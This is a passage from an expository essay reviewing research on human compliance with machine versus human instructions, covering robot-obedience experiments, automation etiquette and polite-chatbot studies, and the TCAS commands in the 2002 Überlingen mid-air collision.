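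Other people's opinions mattered more than the source of the rule. The share of participants who would follow ChatGPT's rule rose from 44% if hardly anyone disapproved of breaking it to 74% if nearly everyone did, a difference of 30 percentage points. In the coins task itself, the difference between ChatGPT and a person was less than half a point. About a third of participants would follow the rule whatever others thought. Trust in AI and attitudes towards it explained little. This suggests that compliance in a control room may depend more on what colleagues think of someone who ignores an alarm than on whether the alarm comes from a computer or a person. However, decisions in a control room have consequences that the coins task deliberately left out.

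### Peers, superiors and humanlike voices

Giving a machine a higher rank does not necessarily make it more persuasive. In an experiment by Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat, published in *Science Robotics* in 2021, people did attention and memory tasks while a Nao robot tried to persuade them to change their answers. The robot acted as a peer for some participants and, for others, as an authority that controlled financial rewards and penalties. Hopkin reports in *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* that the robot was more persuasive as a peer.

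This seems to conflict with Geiskkovitch and colleagues, who suspect that obedience to a robot depends on how much authority people think it has, but the two robots made different kinds of demands. The robot in the file-renaming experiments was running a session, and people generally accept that whoever runs a session decides when it ends. The robot in the memory experiment was disputing what people had just seen or remembered, and its power to fine them was no reason to think its memory was better than theirs. The authority version also combined a superior role with control over money, so people may have disliked the fines rather than the robot's rank.

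An override message often combines a factual claim with an instruction, as in "Automatic feed control is unreliable. Switch valve 12 to manual." The sender's rank could plausibly make an operator more likely to follow the instruction without making the factual claim more believable, especially if the operator's own gauge shows otherwise. No experiment here separates these two effects.

A humanlike manner and voice do not seem to help either, even though people like them. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the AI, the less often they changed their answers. The second used a voice agent and moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges. People preferred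 the humanlike agent but were more influenced by the robotic one. In the third, people played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Those who played a humanlike agent cooperated less as the game went on.

Scott-Sharoni attributes the pattern to automation bias, the tendency to regard machines as more objective than people. An agent that sounds like a person may seem less objective. This would also fit the radar experiment, where the Nao did no better than a disc on wheels, although every robot had the same synthetic voice.

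Georgia Tech goes further in its account, saying that people are more likely to obey AI that sounds robotic. The first three experiments concern opinions and a game, so they do not test obedience in the ordinary sense. The fourth, a self-driving car simulation, is much closer to an operator's job, and people in it did not consistently obey either type of agent. A designer could reasonably take these results as a warning against expecting a friendly voice to raise compliance, but they are weak evidence that a robotic voice would raise it.

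### Messages about how and messages about why

Nearly all of these experiments kept the words fixed and changed the source. *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion*, published in *Psychological Science*, examined whether some kinds of message suit a machine better than others. It starts from construal-level theory, which holds that people can think of an action abstractly, in terms of why someone does it, or concretely, in terms of how. Most people assume that machines have no goals of their own, so they tend to think of a machine in terms of how it carries out a task. A message about how to do something should therefore sound more fitting from a machine than a message about why to do it.

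Across several studies with 1,668 people in total, messages from artificial agents were more persuasive when they focused on how to do something rather than why. The effect depended on whether the agent could learn from its surroundings by itself, because an agent that learns does not match most people's idea of a machine. That idea may have weakened since the experiments, because many people now talk daily with chatbots that discuss aims and reasons fluently.

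The finding could easily lead a designer to strip the reasons out of a system's messages, which would be a misreading. "Why" in this theory refers to the purpose of an action. Consider three additions to "Stop reactor 2":

- "Close valve 12 first, then cut the heater" tells the operator how.
- "This will keep the crew safe" tells the operator why, in the theory's sense.
- "Coolant flow has halved" gives evidence that the instruction is right.

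The theory predicts that the sentence about the valve will work better than the one about the crew when a machine is the source. It offers little basis for predicting the effect of the coolant sentence, which an operator can check against a gauge. In the online version of Milgram's prods, the most effective sentence appealed to what the experiment required, which is closer to a purpose than to evidence. That sentence came from human scientists, and the same appeal might well be less effective from a machine. It would be useful to test all three kinds of sentence with both human and machine sources, particularly if some of the instructions were wrong.

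### Why the experiments disagree

The table lists the main comparisons, including a 2019 experiment by Schneeberger and colleagues. In that experiment, an animated character or a human instructor on a video call asked people to do up to 18 increasingly embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse.

| Experiment | Task | Human source | Obeyed human | Obeyed machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues | Renaming files for up to 80 minutes | Experimenter in a lab coat | 86% | 46% |
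| Haring and colleagues, cadets | Practising on radar images | Senior cadet | 27.6 minutes | 7.8 to 11.4 minutes |
| Maj and colleagues | Renaming files | Experimenter | 75% | 63% |
| Schneeberger and colleagues | Up to 18 embarrassing acts | Instructor on video | about 45% | about 45% |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Ten apparent electric shocks | Professor | 90% | 90% |
| Suri and colleagues | Waiting while coins vanish | Anonymous stranger | 63.9% | 64.3% |

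The gaps between obedience to humans and to machines appear in long, dull tasks, where people decide again and again whether to carry on. Small differences in authority can add up over many decisions. Suppose that each time people feel like stopping, 98% carry on if a human gave the order and 95% if a machine did. After 15 such moments, 74% are still obeying the human and 46% the machine. If this is right, the machine's disadvantage should be small for a shutdown message, which asks for one decision, and larger for an instruction such as checking a gauge every hour through the night.

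Length may contribute, but it can't fully explain Schneeberger and colleagues' result. At the same rates, 18 requests should have produced about 70% obedience to the human and 40% to the animated character, but the researchers found no difference. Ten shocks should have produced 82% and 60%, a gap the researchers might just have missed with 40 participants.

Refusing someone who is sitting next to you is uncomfortable, and a machine may cause less of that discomfort. Haring and colleagues tested the effect of presence by giving half of the civilians a coach in the room and the other half a coach on live video. People persisted for 15.6 minutes with a coach in the room and 11.7 minutes with one on video. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and there was no sign that it was larger for the human coach than for the robots. With ten people in each combination of coach and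 setting, the experiment was too small to detect a subtle effect. An effect of presence is consistent with the two experiments in which both sources were on a screen and did equally well, but it does not explain why a robot in the room did as well as a professor in the shock experiment.

Obedience in the shortened shock procedure is generally so high that a robot with less authority than the professor could still have matched him. This ceiling effect cannot explain the result with the coins, where over a third of people broke the rule and compliance could have risen or fallen.

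In every one of these studies, human researchers had invited the participants, explained the task and given the machine its role. Cormier and colleagues, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, raise the possibility that participants attributed the robot's authority to a person. People who seemed to obey the robot may have been obeying the researchers who had left it in charge. The rule about the coins likewise appeared in the researchers' own instructions, no matter who was said to have chosen it. In related work that Suri and colleagues describe, compliance was much the same whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, a political opponent or a stranger.

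If the machine and the human get the same authority from the researchers, the gap in compliance between them should depend on how much authority the particular human adds. An anonymous Prolific user adds none, and there was no gap. A person in a lab coat adds a good deal. The coach in the cadet experiment probably did too, since she was in her fourth year at the academy and most of the participants were in their first. Her seniority makes the largest gap in the radar experiments look more like an effect of rank than a difference between people and machines. The professor in the shock experiment is an exception, because he should have added a lot of authority. A ceiling effect could explain this, but that explanation is post hoc.

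A coach can also lose the authority an experimenter gives it if it seems unhelpful. In the radar experiments, the experimenter told participants that the coach was there to help them learn, but several complained afterwards that its feedback was no use. Haring and colleagues suggest that this undermined the robots in particular, because people are less tolerant of mistakes from machines. The human coaches gave the same feedback, but ordinary social pressure may have made up for it.

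Of the four explanations, borrowed legitimacy fits the most results. If it is correct, operators should follow a shutdown message from a machine almost as often as one from a person, provided site rules tell them to follow it. If a supervisor then repeats the message in person, more operators should comply, whether or not the message is right. This adds pressure but no new evidence if the supervisor has only read the same screen.

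People sometimes obey a machine even when nobody has told them it has any right to give orders. In a 2018 experiment by Agrawal and Williams, a robot guarded the exit of a building and gave firm instructions with its arms and voice. About 60% of people complied. Its position at the door may have implied that the building's owner had put it there.

In the most worrying case, from research described by Science in Poland, a robot guided people out of a burning building, and most of them followed it even when it chose a dark room with no visible exit. They complied despite seeing evidence that the robot was wrong. Maj suggests programming robots to warn people that the robots can make mistakes. This change of wording would be easy to make, but telling people that the decision was theirs greatly reduced compliance in the beetle experiments, and a warning might have the same effect. Some people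 could then stop following a robot that is leading them to the right exit.

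## Polite and impolite automation

An AI system that tells its operator to stop work is instructing the person in charge of it. An employee instructing a manager would usually soften the request, and researchers have tested whether machines should do the same. They call the subject automation etiquette, the degree to which a machine's messages follow the manners expected between people, including politeness and not interrupting. The results conflict, partly because "polite" meant something different in each of the main experiments.

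### How threatening a request is

The standard theory of politeness comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. They start from the idea that everyone wants two things from other people, which are to be approved of and to be left free to act. Together these wants make up a person's "face". A criticism threatens the first want and a request threatens the second. Brown and Levinson express the seriousness of a threat as a sum:

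W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the threat, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how much the request imposes on the hearer by the standards of their culture. As W rises, speakers tend to move from a bare command to friendly phrasing, then to apologies and hedges, then to hints. If W is high enough, they keep quiet.

Suppose we score each term from 1 to 5. The scores below are invented, but the order seems reasonable.

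| Request | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift supervisor to operator: stop reactor 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| AI system to operator: check a gauge | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| AI system to operator: stop reactor 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 |

The system's shutdown message gets nearly the highest possible score. P is at its maximum because the operator can switch the system off. D is high because people feel distant from machines. In the coin experiment, they felt less close to ChatGPT than to an anonymous stranger. Even a trivial request from the system scores higher than the supervisor's order to stop the reactor. By this measure, the system should write something like "Sorry to interrupt, but would it be possible to stop reactor 2?"

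That message would be strange during a coolant leak, and Brown and Levinson don't really recommend it. They allow for bare commands when both sides know that speed matters, which is why people don't resent a shout of "Look out!" A shutdown message with a very high W can therefore still be better blunt, provided the operator agrees that it is an emergency. If the operator doubts this, the bluntness may seem rude.

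The theory also describes how people choose their words but hardly addresses whether the hearer then complies. Applying it to machines means assuming that people react to a machine's manners as they would to a person's. *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (Guyton, 2021) offers some support for this, citing research in which people treated even very basic computers politely. A message without courtesies may not seem neutral, however. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2024), in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, point out that plain wording can seem impolite simply because it does nothing to soften the threat.

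### Engine faults and an impatient assistant

In 2004 Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller published the experiment that most later work on automation etiquette starts from. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, used a flight simulator. They flew with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, which kept them busy, while an automated aid monitored the engines, warned of possible faults, and recommended which readings to check to diagnose them. A typical message contained a warning that one engine reading was nearing its yellow zone, the request "please check", and a second reading to compare it with.

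With good etiquette, the aid gave a five-second warning before each piece of advice. It stayed silent if the participant was already looking up the relevant reading, and it waited for the participant to finish each check before suggesting the next. With bad etiquette, the aid gave advice without warning, even when the participant was already doing what it advised, and it urged the next check too early. The researchers also varied whether the advice was correct 8 times in 10 or 6 times in 10.

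People diagnosed more faults correctly when the aid was more reliable and when it was more polite. The polite aid that was right 60% of the time led to almost as many correct diagnoses as the rude aid that was right 80% of the time, and the difference was not significant. Trust ratings followed the same pattern.

Parasuraman and Miller manipulated interruption and impatience. Pak and colleagues summarise this as a comparison of polite and rude automation, which could make readers think the phrasing changed. The result concerns the timing of messages, and it is weak evidence for adding "please" or "sorry" to them.

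The rude aid may have done harm by interrupting people rather than by being rude, since an interruption halfway through a diagnosis makes the diagnosis harder whether or not anyone takes offence. To check this, Parasuraman and Miller gave four more people a general reminder to monitor the engines, which either interrupted them or didn't. The interruptions had no significant effect on diagnosis or trust, so the researchers concluded that the harm came from nagging people about a task they were already doing. Four people are far too few to support that conclusion. The main comparison was also small, and with 16 participants it could have missed a fairly large difference between the courteous and the rude aid.

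Designers should worry a little that good manners raised trust in an aid that was wrong four times in ten, since manners are no evidence of accuracy. Because the experiment measured correct diagnoses overall, it doesn't show whether courtesy made people follow more of the wrong advice (overcompliance).

Holding back a message can also be a mistake. Parasuraman and Miller describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground off Nantucket after the cable from its GPS antenna frayed. The autopilot switched to estimating the ship's position without correcting for wind and tide, and it gave the crew no prominent alert. People would have expected a human navigator who lost the signal to speak up at once. Good etiquette in their sense therefore includes interrupting to report something important.

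Pak and colleagues report that later attempts to reproduce the benefits of etiquette for trust have had mixed results. Guyton notes that a 2006 study by Miller's team did find that rude messages reduced both compliance and trust.

### When rude feedback helped

Guyton set out to confirm the benefits of courtesy with many more people and found signs of the opposite. He analysed data from 204 students, who did a matching task online. Half played a taxi dispatcher and had ten seconds to pair the closest taxi and customer on a map. The other half did the same task with friendly and enemy units on a battlefield, so that mistakes would seem more serious. An automated aid listed the possible pairs. In some blocks of 50 trials the list was unsorted, and in others it ranked the pairs from best to worst, which amounts to recommending a decision. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

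Only the feedback after each answer varied in politeness. Polite feedback praised correct answers and apologised when an answer was wrong ("I'm sorry, that's incorrect, you will get the next one"). Rude feedback merely confirmed correct answers and blamed people for wrong ones ("you are wrong, you cost the company the fare"). The rude version also showed errors in red with exclamation marks, so the two versions differed in more than wording.

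When the aid ranked the options, people chose correctly 73.6% of the time with rude feedback and 71.1% with polite feedback. Etiquette made no reliable difference with the unsorted list. In the taxi version, people chose correctly 68.9% of the time with rude feedback and 64.3% with polite feedback, but etiquette made no difference in the battlefield version.

These effects are small. The gap with ranked options is about one extra correct answer in a block of 50, and etiquette explained roughly 1% of the variation in scores. The gap is also less certain than it appears in the thesis. Guyton's test has 392 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent data it rests on, but only 204 people took part. We would expect this if the analysis treated each person's two blocks as coming from different people. If so, the test overstated the amount of independent data, because someone who is good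 at the task will tend to do well in both blocks, and the 2.5-point difference might not be statistically significant in a stricter test.

The obvious explanation for the gain is that rude feedback made people rely on the aid more. With ranked options, the rude group rated their reliance on it at 59.8 on a scale from 10 to 100, and the polite group at 53. More reliance helps only if the aid is better than the person. If a dispatcher gets 65% right alone, following the 80% aid instead of her own judgment raises her chance of being right by 15 points, while following the 60% aid lowers it by 5.

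*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* fits this account. It reports that rude etiquette increased reliance and improved performance in the condition with the most capable aid, which ranked the options and was right 80% of the time. On this reading, rudeness did not make participants better at judging the advice.

The article almost certainly reports the same experiment as Guyton's thesis, though it could easily be mistaken for independent support. Both have the same two tasks, the same kinds of aid and the same reliability levels, and a 2023 preprint by Guyton, Pak and Rovira has the article's title. An earlier conference abstract, also called *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, describes the study as still to be done. The finding that rudeness can help has therefore appeared in several places,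 but it comes from only one set of participants.

The feedback in Guyton's experiment also differs considerably from a shutdown message. No participant received a rude instruction, and Guyton acknowledges that feedback after a decision is probably much weaker than a command before it.

### A polite chatbot that is often wrong

Pak and colleagues suspected that if a less polite tone makes people rely on automation, it should also make them easier to mislead. They gave 196 students a quiz of 30 hard multiple-choice questions. Of these students, 120 had help from a simulated chatbot, which used a neutral tone with 68 and a polite tone with 52. The chatbot was right on 21 questions and gave a fluent but false answer, or hallucination, on the other 9. Each false answer matched one of the choices, so the researchers could see who had believed it.

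Students without the chatbot got 39% of the questions right, those with the neutral chatbot 68%, and those with the polite one 69%. The two chatbot groups differed more in how they handled the false answers.

| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers followed, of 21 | 19.2 | 18.6 |
| False answers followed, of 9 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quiz questions right, of 30 | 20.4 | 20.7 |

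The counts come from converting the paper's proportions, which seem to be shares of all 30 questions. If they were separate shares of the 21 correct and 9 false answers, the polite group could not have scored more than 68%, but it scored 69%. On this reading, people accepted about 83% of the false answers from the neutral chatbot and 67% of those from the polite one. The drop in false answers accepted was highly significant, but the small drop in correct answers followed could be due to chance.

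Pak and colleagues also ran a signal detection analysis. Their sensitivity index (A′), which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, rose from 0.79 to 0.80. Their bias index (B″), which runs from −1 for accepting very readily to +1 for great caution, rose from 0.10 to 0.20. Greater caution here means a stricter standard for accepting an answer, not taking longer over it. The statistical models, which also accounted for where people studied, explained 8% of the variation in sensitivity and 12% of the variation in bias. The researchers call the effects modest.

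However, both indices appear to use shares of all 30 questions, but signal detection needs separate rates for correct and false answers. Recalculating d′, the measure from the earlier reactor example, from the group averages gives about 0.4 for the neutral chatbot and 0.8 for the polite one, so the improvement in sensitivity may be larger than the paper reports. The change in caution is less certain, because with the corrected rates B″ shows slightly less caution, while the bias measure from the reactor example still shows more.

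It is unclear whether politeness caused the improvement. The researchers had a language model rewrite each answer with polite phrases, and this changed more than the tone. One false answer credited the design of Hearst Castle, a Californian mansion, to an invented Italian immigrant. Its polite version ended by saying that his forgotten role "warrants polite further inquiry", which is almost an invitation to doubt it. Phrases like "with respect" are also odd in an encyclopedia-style answer, which alone could make people read more carefully. Pak and colleagues suggest a possible novelty effect, but doubt that two polite phrases per answer would be novel enough to cause one.

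The task also differs from an operator's. Participants had to rate the chatbot's expertise, the quality of its answer and their trust in it before they could respond, so everyone had a reason to stop and think. An operator with an alarm sounding would have less chance to notice that a message was wrong.

### Self-confidence, arousal and workload

In both Guyton's study and the chatbot study, people followed the automation less when it was more polite, so the two results are easier to reconcile than they look. Following it less slightly hurt people's performance when the aid was usually better than they were, and helped when the task was to avoid being fooled. Researchers have proposed three reasons why a machine's politeness might have this effect.

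The first is self-confidence. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* describes the traditional view that people depend on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Being told off for every mistake could plausibly make people trust themselves less than the automation. In Guyton's study, people who got rude feedback were slightly less confident that they could manage without the aid (62.8 compared with 66.7 on the same scale as reliance), but he did not test whether lower confidence led to greater reliance. Pak and colleagues asked people to rate their knowledge of each topic and found no difference between the polite and neutral groups, so self-confidence probably doesn't explain the chatbot result.

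Arousal, or how alert and keyed up a person is, might also matter. Guyton suggests that rude feedback kept people alert or made them want to beat the machine. Neither experiment measured arousal. The closest evidence is that people who got rude feedback rated the task as more important and more pressured, and that this effect was larger in the taxi version, where they also performed better. This fits Guyton's suggestion, but participants' answers to the three questions behind the rating agreed poorly with one another, and they gave those answers only at the end.

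Workload is the least convincing explanation, because it is used to explain both more reliance on automation and less. Rude feedback raised reported workload in Guyton's study, and the theory is that overloaded people turn to the aid. In the chatbot study, people found the polite version more mentally demanding (4.7 compared with 3.8 on average), and the researchers take this as a sign that people were checking the answers more carefully. Guyton's own results also fit the explanation poorly, because rude feedback reliably raised workload only in the battlefield version, where it didn't improve accuracy.

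### Asking people to change their plans

None of these experiments required people to give up something they wanted to do, as a shutdown message often does. *Polite But Boring?* is one of the closest recent tests of that situation, though it doesn't replicate any of the experiments above. Its 158 participants imagined having a plan, such as ordering a burger and fries or watering the garden with a hose, and a chatbot then tried to talk them out of it. Direct messages ("You should not use a hosepipe") led to more resistance and weaker intentions to comply than polite ones, although people found the polite messages dull. A third style, in which the chatbot seemed to blurt out its disapproval and then correct itself, fell between the two in persuasiveness.

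Politeness increased willingness to comply here, whereas it seemed to reduce reliance in the taxi and quiz experiments. The type of message may explain the difference. A quiz taker wants the right answer and has nothing to gain by rejecting the chatbot's, while someone who has already decided on a burger may resent being told to eat vegetables. An operator in the middle of a production run is probably more like the burger eater. However, participants only reported what they would do in an imagined situation, and the polite messages often included a reason that the direct ones lacked, such as that a meal "could be a healthier option". Those reasons could explain part of the increase.

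The same paper describes research by Carpenter and Pascual on adding "but you are free" to a direct request. People found this less threatening than either a direct or a polite request, and were more likely to comply. In the beetle experiments, reminding people that the decision was theirs had the opposite effect, probably because they had strong objections to killing beetles and took the permission to refuse at face value, whereas people without strong objections take it as a courtesy. If so, "The final decision is yours" would do little harm when an operator is inclined to agree with a shutdown message, and would lower compliance most among operators who already think the message is wrong, which could be useful if their doubts are well founded.

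Courteous timing seems safer than courteous wording. An alarm that keeps repeating "Stop reactor 2" while the operator is already stopping it adds no information and gets in the way, so removing the repetition loses nothing. Polite wording, however, takes extra time to read or hear. The polite chatbot's answers were about 14% longer than the neutral ones, which hardly matters in a quiz but could matter to someone with only a few seconds to act.

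## Collision-avoidance commands in the cockpit

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners tracks nearby aircraft and, when a collision looks likely, gives the pilots a spoken command without polite wording, such as "Climb, climb". It doesn't control the aircraft, so it can prevent a collision only if the pilots comply.

TCAS receives signals from other aircraft's transponders, which are radio devices that report an aircraft's altitude. Every second it recalculates how long each aircraft will take to reach its closest point, and whether it will pass at a safe vertical distance. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, describes what happens at cruising altitude when two aircraft are on course to pass too close:

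1. At 48 seconds before the closest point, the pilots hear "Traffic, traffic". This is a condition message. They should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they must not manoeuvre on this message alone.
2. At 35 seconds, they hear a command to climb or descend. A dial marks the required vertical speed in green and the speeds to avoid in red. The pilot flying should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.
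3. If the danger persists, a stronger command follows, such as "Increase climb, increase climb". Once it has passed, the pilots hear "Clear of conflict".

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate their commands, so that one crew hears "Climb" and the other "Descend". A pilot who does the opposite of the command is therefore likely to fly towards the other aircraft.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

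On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles. Their controller, in Zurich, was working alone at two workstations and dealing with a late arrival elsewhere. He noticed the conflict less than a minute before the aircraft collided.

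| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew begins to descend. TCAS: "Climb, climb" | TCAS: "Descend, descend". The crew starts to comply within about two seconds |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "Increase descent, increase descent" |
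| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller misses the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "Increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The cockpit recording shows that the Tupolev crew noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the TCAS command, the copilot said, "It says climb." The captain replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The pilot flying then pulled back on the control column, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot soon pushed the column forward again. The timing suggests that the crew was wavering until the controller repeated himself.

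The two instructions differed in wording as well as source. The TCAS command was one repeated word. The controller said "descend flight level 350, expedite, I have crossing traffic", giving a reason and asking for speed. The BFU is inconsistent about how urgent this sounded. In its analysis of the captain's decision, the BFU says the controller's words and tone conveyed considerable urgency, but in its formal findings it criticises his phrasing as not urgent enough for the situation. He also spoke first, and the investigators believe the crew would have followed TCAS if he hadn't. A single accident can't show how much the crew's choice depended on his wording, his position or his timing.

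Either instruction could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had acted on the same plan. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so the Boeing would have passed well above it if it had stayed at 36,000 feet. The controller's instruction became fatal because the Boeing crew was obeying TCAS and descending too. The captain could not have known this from either instruction alone.

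One of several explanations the BFU offers for his decision is that he may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other crew the opposite command. A message such as "Climb, other aircraft told to descend" would have included that fact. But it would have taken longer to say, and TCAS could not have guaranteed that the other crew would obey.

TCAS also responded poorly when pilots did not follow its commands. Its last command to the Tupolev was "Increase climb", although the aircraft had not climbed during the encounter and was descending at about 1,800 feet per minute. TCAS could reverse its commands, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, among other conditions. The designers included these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust TCAS less. The two aircraft descended almost level with each other, so the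 conditions were never met. A later version of TCAS has better logic for this situation.

### Which authority came first

The TCAS command "Climb, climb" could hardly have been clearer, but the documents that should have established whether TCAS or the controller had priority were ambiguous.

The Tupolev's operations manual described looking out of the window and following controllers' instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command. The TCAS manufacturer's guide required pilots to follow these commands but called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that TCAS mattered only when no controller was available. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, left pilots free to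 use their best judgment. ICAO's clearest warning against opposite manoeuvres was in a volume of mainly technical specifications.

The BFU objected to a German regulation that described manoeuvres as based on "recommendations" from collision-avoidance equipment, because the word implied that pilots could choose whether to follow them. TCAS commands have a similarly mild official name, "resolution advisories". The correct advice, to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicted with it, was in a European guidance leaflet, but the leaflet had no legal force for either airline.

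Lack of training was a problem as well as unclear precedence. The Tupolev crew had not practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator, because their simulators lacked the equipment. The Boeing pilots had, but their exercises never included a controller who contradicted TCAS, and no controller contradicted them that night. Their prompt response shows that trained pilots can obey a machine within seconds, but not what they would have done in the Tupolev captain's place.

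A similar conflict had already occurred over Japan in January 2001, when a controller told Japan Air Lines flight 907 to descend, meaning to instruct another flight. TCAS commanded the crew to climb, but they followed the controller and narrowly avoided a collision. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) uses the case to show that listeners may have to choose between conflicting warnings. These two cases show that trained crews sometimes follow a controller instead of TCAS. They don't show how often, because crews who follow TCAS in the same situation usually land safely, and nobody publishes their cockpit conversations.

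The BFU recommended a firm rule in October 2002 on whether TCAS or the controller takes precedence, and ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS command immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a TCAS command.

Such a strict rule makes sense because pilots rarely have better evidence than TCAS. The aircraft over Überlingen were approaching each other at about 710 knots in the dark. Both crews saw the other aircraft at some point, but neither could judge its distance or relative height well enough to recognize the danger until a few seconds before impact. In signal detection terms, pilots in this position have little sensitivity of their own, and wrongly refusing a command can kill everyone on board, so they should be extremely ready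 to comply. An operator with a reliable gauge and several minutes to read it has much more reason to question a message. The same rule could do harm in that setting, especially if the system is often wrong.

When a rule lets one authority overrule another, the one overruled also has to know it has happened. Controllers were already supposed to stop giving instructions once a pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre. The Boeing crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, partly because the radio frequency was busy, and the controller didn't hear the report. The BFU therefore recommended sending TCAS commands to controllers automatically. If a plant's rules put an AI system's shutdown messages above a supervisor's instructions, the supervisor should see those messages as soon as the operator does.

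### "Adjust vertical speed, adjust"

The clearest failure of wording in TCAS involved a different command, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". In 2002, this was the spoken message when an aircraft only needed to climb or descend more slowly. The designers always meant a reduction, but the wording did not specify one, and it was the same whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

The pilot had to read the rest of the instruction from the dial. The BFU lists four possible limits (0, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute) for an aircraft climbing too fast and the same four for one descending too fast, so one phrase could stand for eight different instructions.

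Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet per minute towards its assigned altitude, and another aircraft is flying level 1,000 feet above that altitude. TCAS calculates that the climb is too fast and calls for no more than 1,000 feet per minute. The pilot hears "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". A pilot who expects an emergency command to require a vigorous manoeuvre might well pull up, towards the other aircraft.

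Some pilots made this mistake and increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. In 2008 a new standard for TCAS, version 7.1, replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". European rules required existing airliners to have the new version by December 2015.

"Level off" names an action that pilots perform on every flight, and it means the same thing whether they are climbing or descending. The old phrase was also worded as a command, but pilots had to work out the action themselves. It therefore had one of the main drawbacks of a condition message, without stating the problem. Experiments that directly compare naming the problem with naming the action can test this more precisely.

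But the designers also simplified the manoeuvre. Pilots now always aim for a vertical speed of zero, instead of having to find one of several limits on the dial. Fewer mistakes after the change could be due to the simpler manoeuvre, the clearer phrase or both. The two are hard to separate, because no two-word phrase could have conveyed all eight of the old instructions. Similarly, if an AI system that composes its own messages keeps producing vague ones, the actions they call for may be too complicated to explain in the time available.

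Clear wording doesn't guarantee compliance, even in trained professionals. In 2007 James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that only 13% of pilots' responses to TCAS commands around Boston were as quick and vigorous as TCAS is designed for. Another 63% were in the right direction but slower or gentler, and 24% were in the opposite direction. Many of the pilots who did the opposite may have seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to obey. That judgment is sometimes right, but it is risky when the other aircraft also has TCAS, because its crew may be following a command coordinated with theirs. These figures predate version 7.1, so they don't show how pilots respond to the new phrase.

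### Hints from junior crew

TCAS can give blunt commands because the rules now give them priority. Junior crew members have no such priority, and they tend to speak less directly. Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked airline pilots what they would say to get a colleague to deal with a problem such as bad weather ahead. Captains mostly chose commands, while first officers mostly hinted. Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness predicts this difference, because it holds that a request is more threatening when the hearer has more power over the speaker.

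The Tupolev copilot had even less standing than usual because an instructor had joined the flight and was in command, which left the copilot in a rear seat with no assigned duties. The BFU thinks he probably favoured following TCAS, but that he was not assertive enough to make the captain reconsider. He said "It says climb", which repeated a command the captain could hear for himself. He never said that the crew ought to climb, or that TCAS had priority over the controller. More forceful wording might have helped, but the captain had already made his decision, and the controller was about to reinforce it.

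Pandolfo and colleagues studied such exchanges in recordings from 45 crashes and near misses. They found 172 occasions when someone raised a safety concern, and examined what the listener did next. Some speakers only hinted at their concern by asking a question, which the listener could answer without noticing the concern.

In 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco had lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. Other airliners were waiting on the taxiway. The crew told the controller that they could see lights on the runway and asked him to confirm that they could land. He replied, correctly, that the runway was clear. A pilot on the ground then radioed, "Where's this guy going? He's on the taxiway!", and the controller ordered the crew to abort the landing.

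In 1979, the first officer of an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight over Antarctica asked where Mount Erebus was. A guide in the cockpit told him it was 20 or 25 miles to the left. The mountain was straight ahead, and the aircraft hit it.

An AI system that asks "Is coolant flow to reactor 2 as expected?" could get the same kind of answer. The operator might check the production schedule, say yes, and never learn that the system had detected a drop in flow. A system that ranks below its operator should therefore state its concern directly, even if a human subordinate would feel rude doing so.

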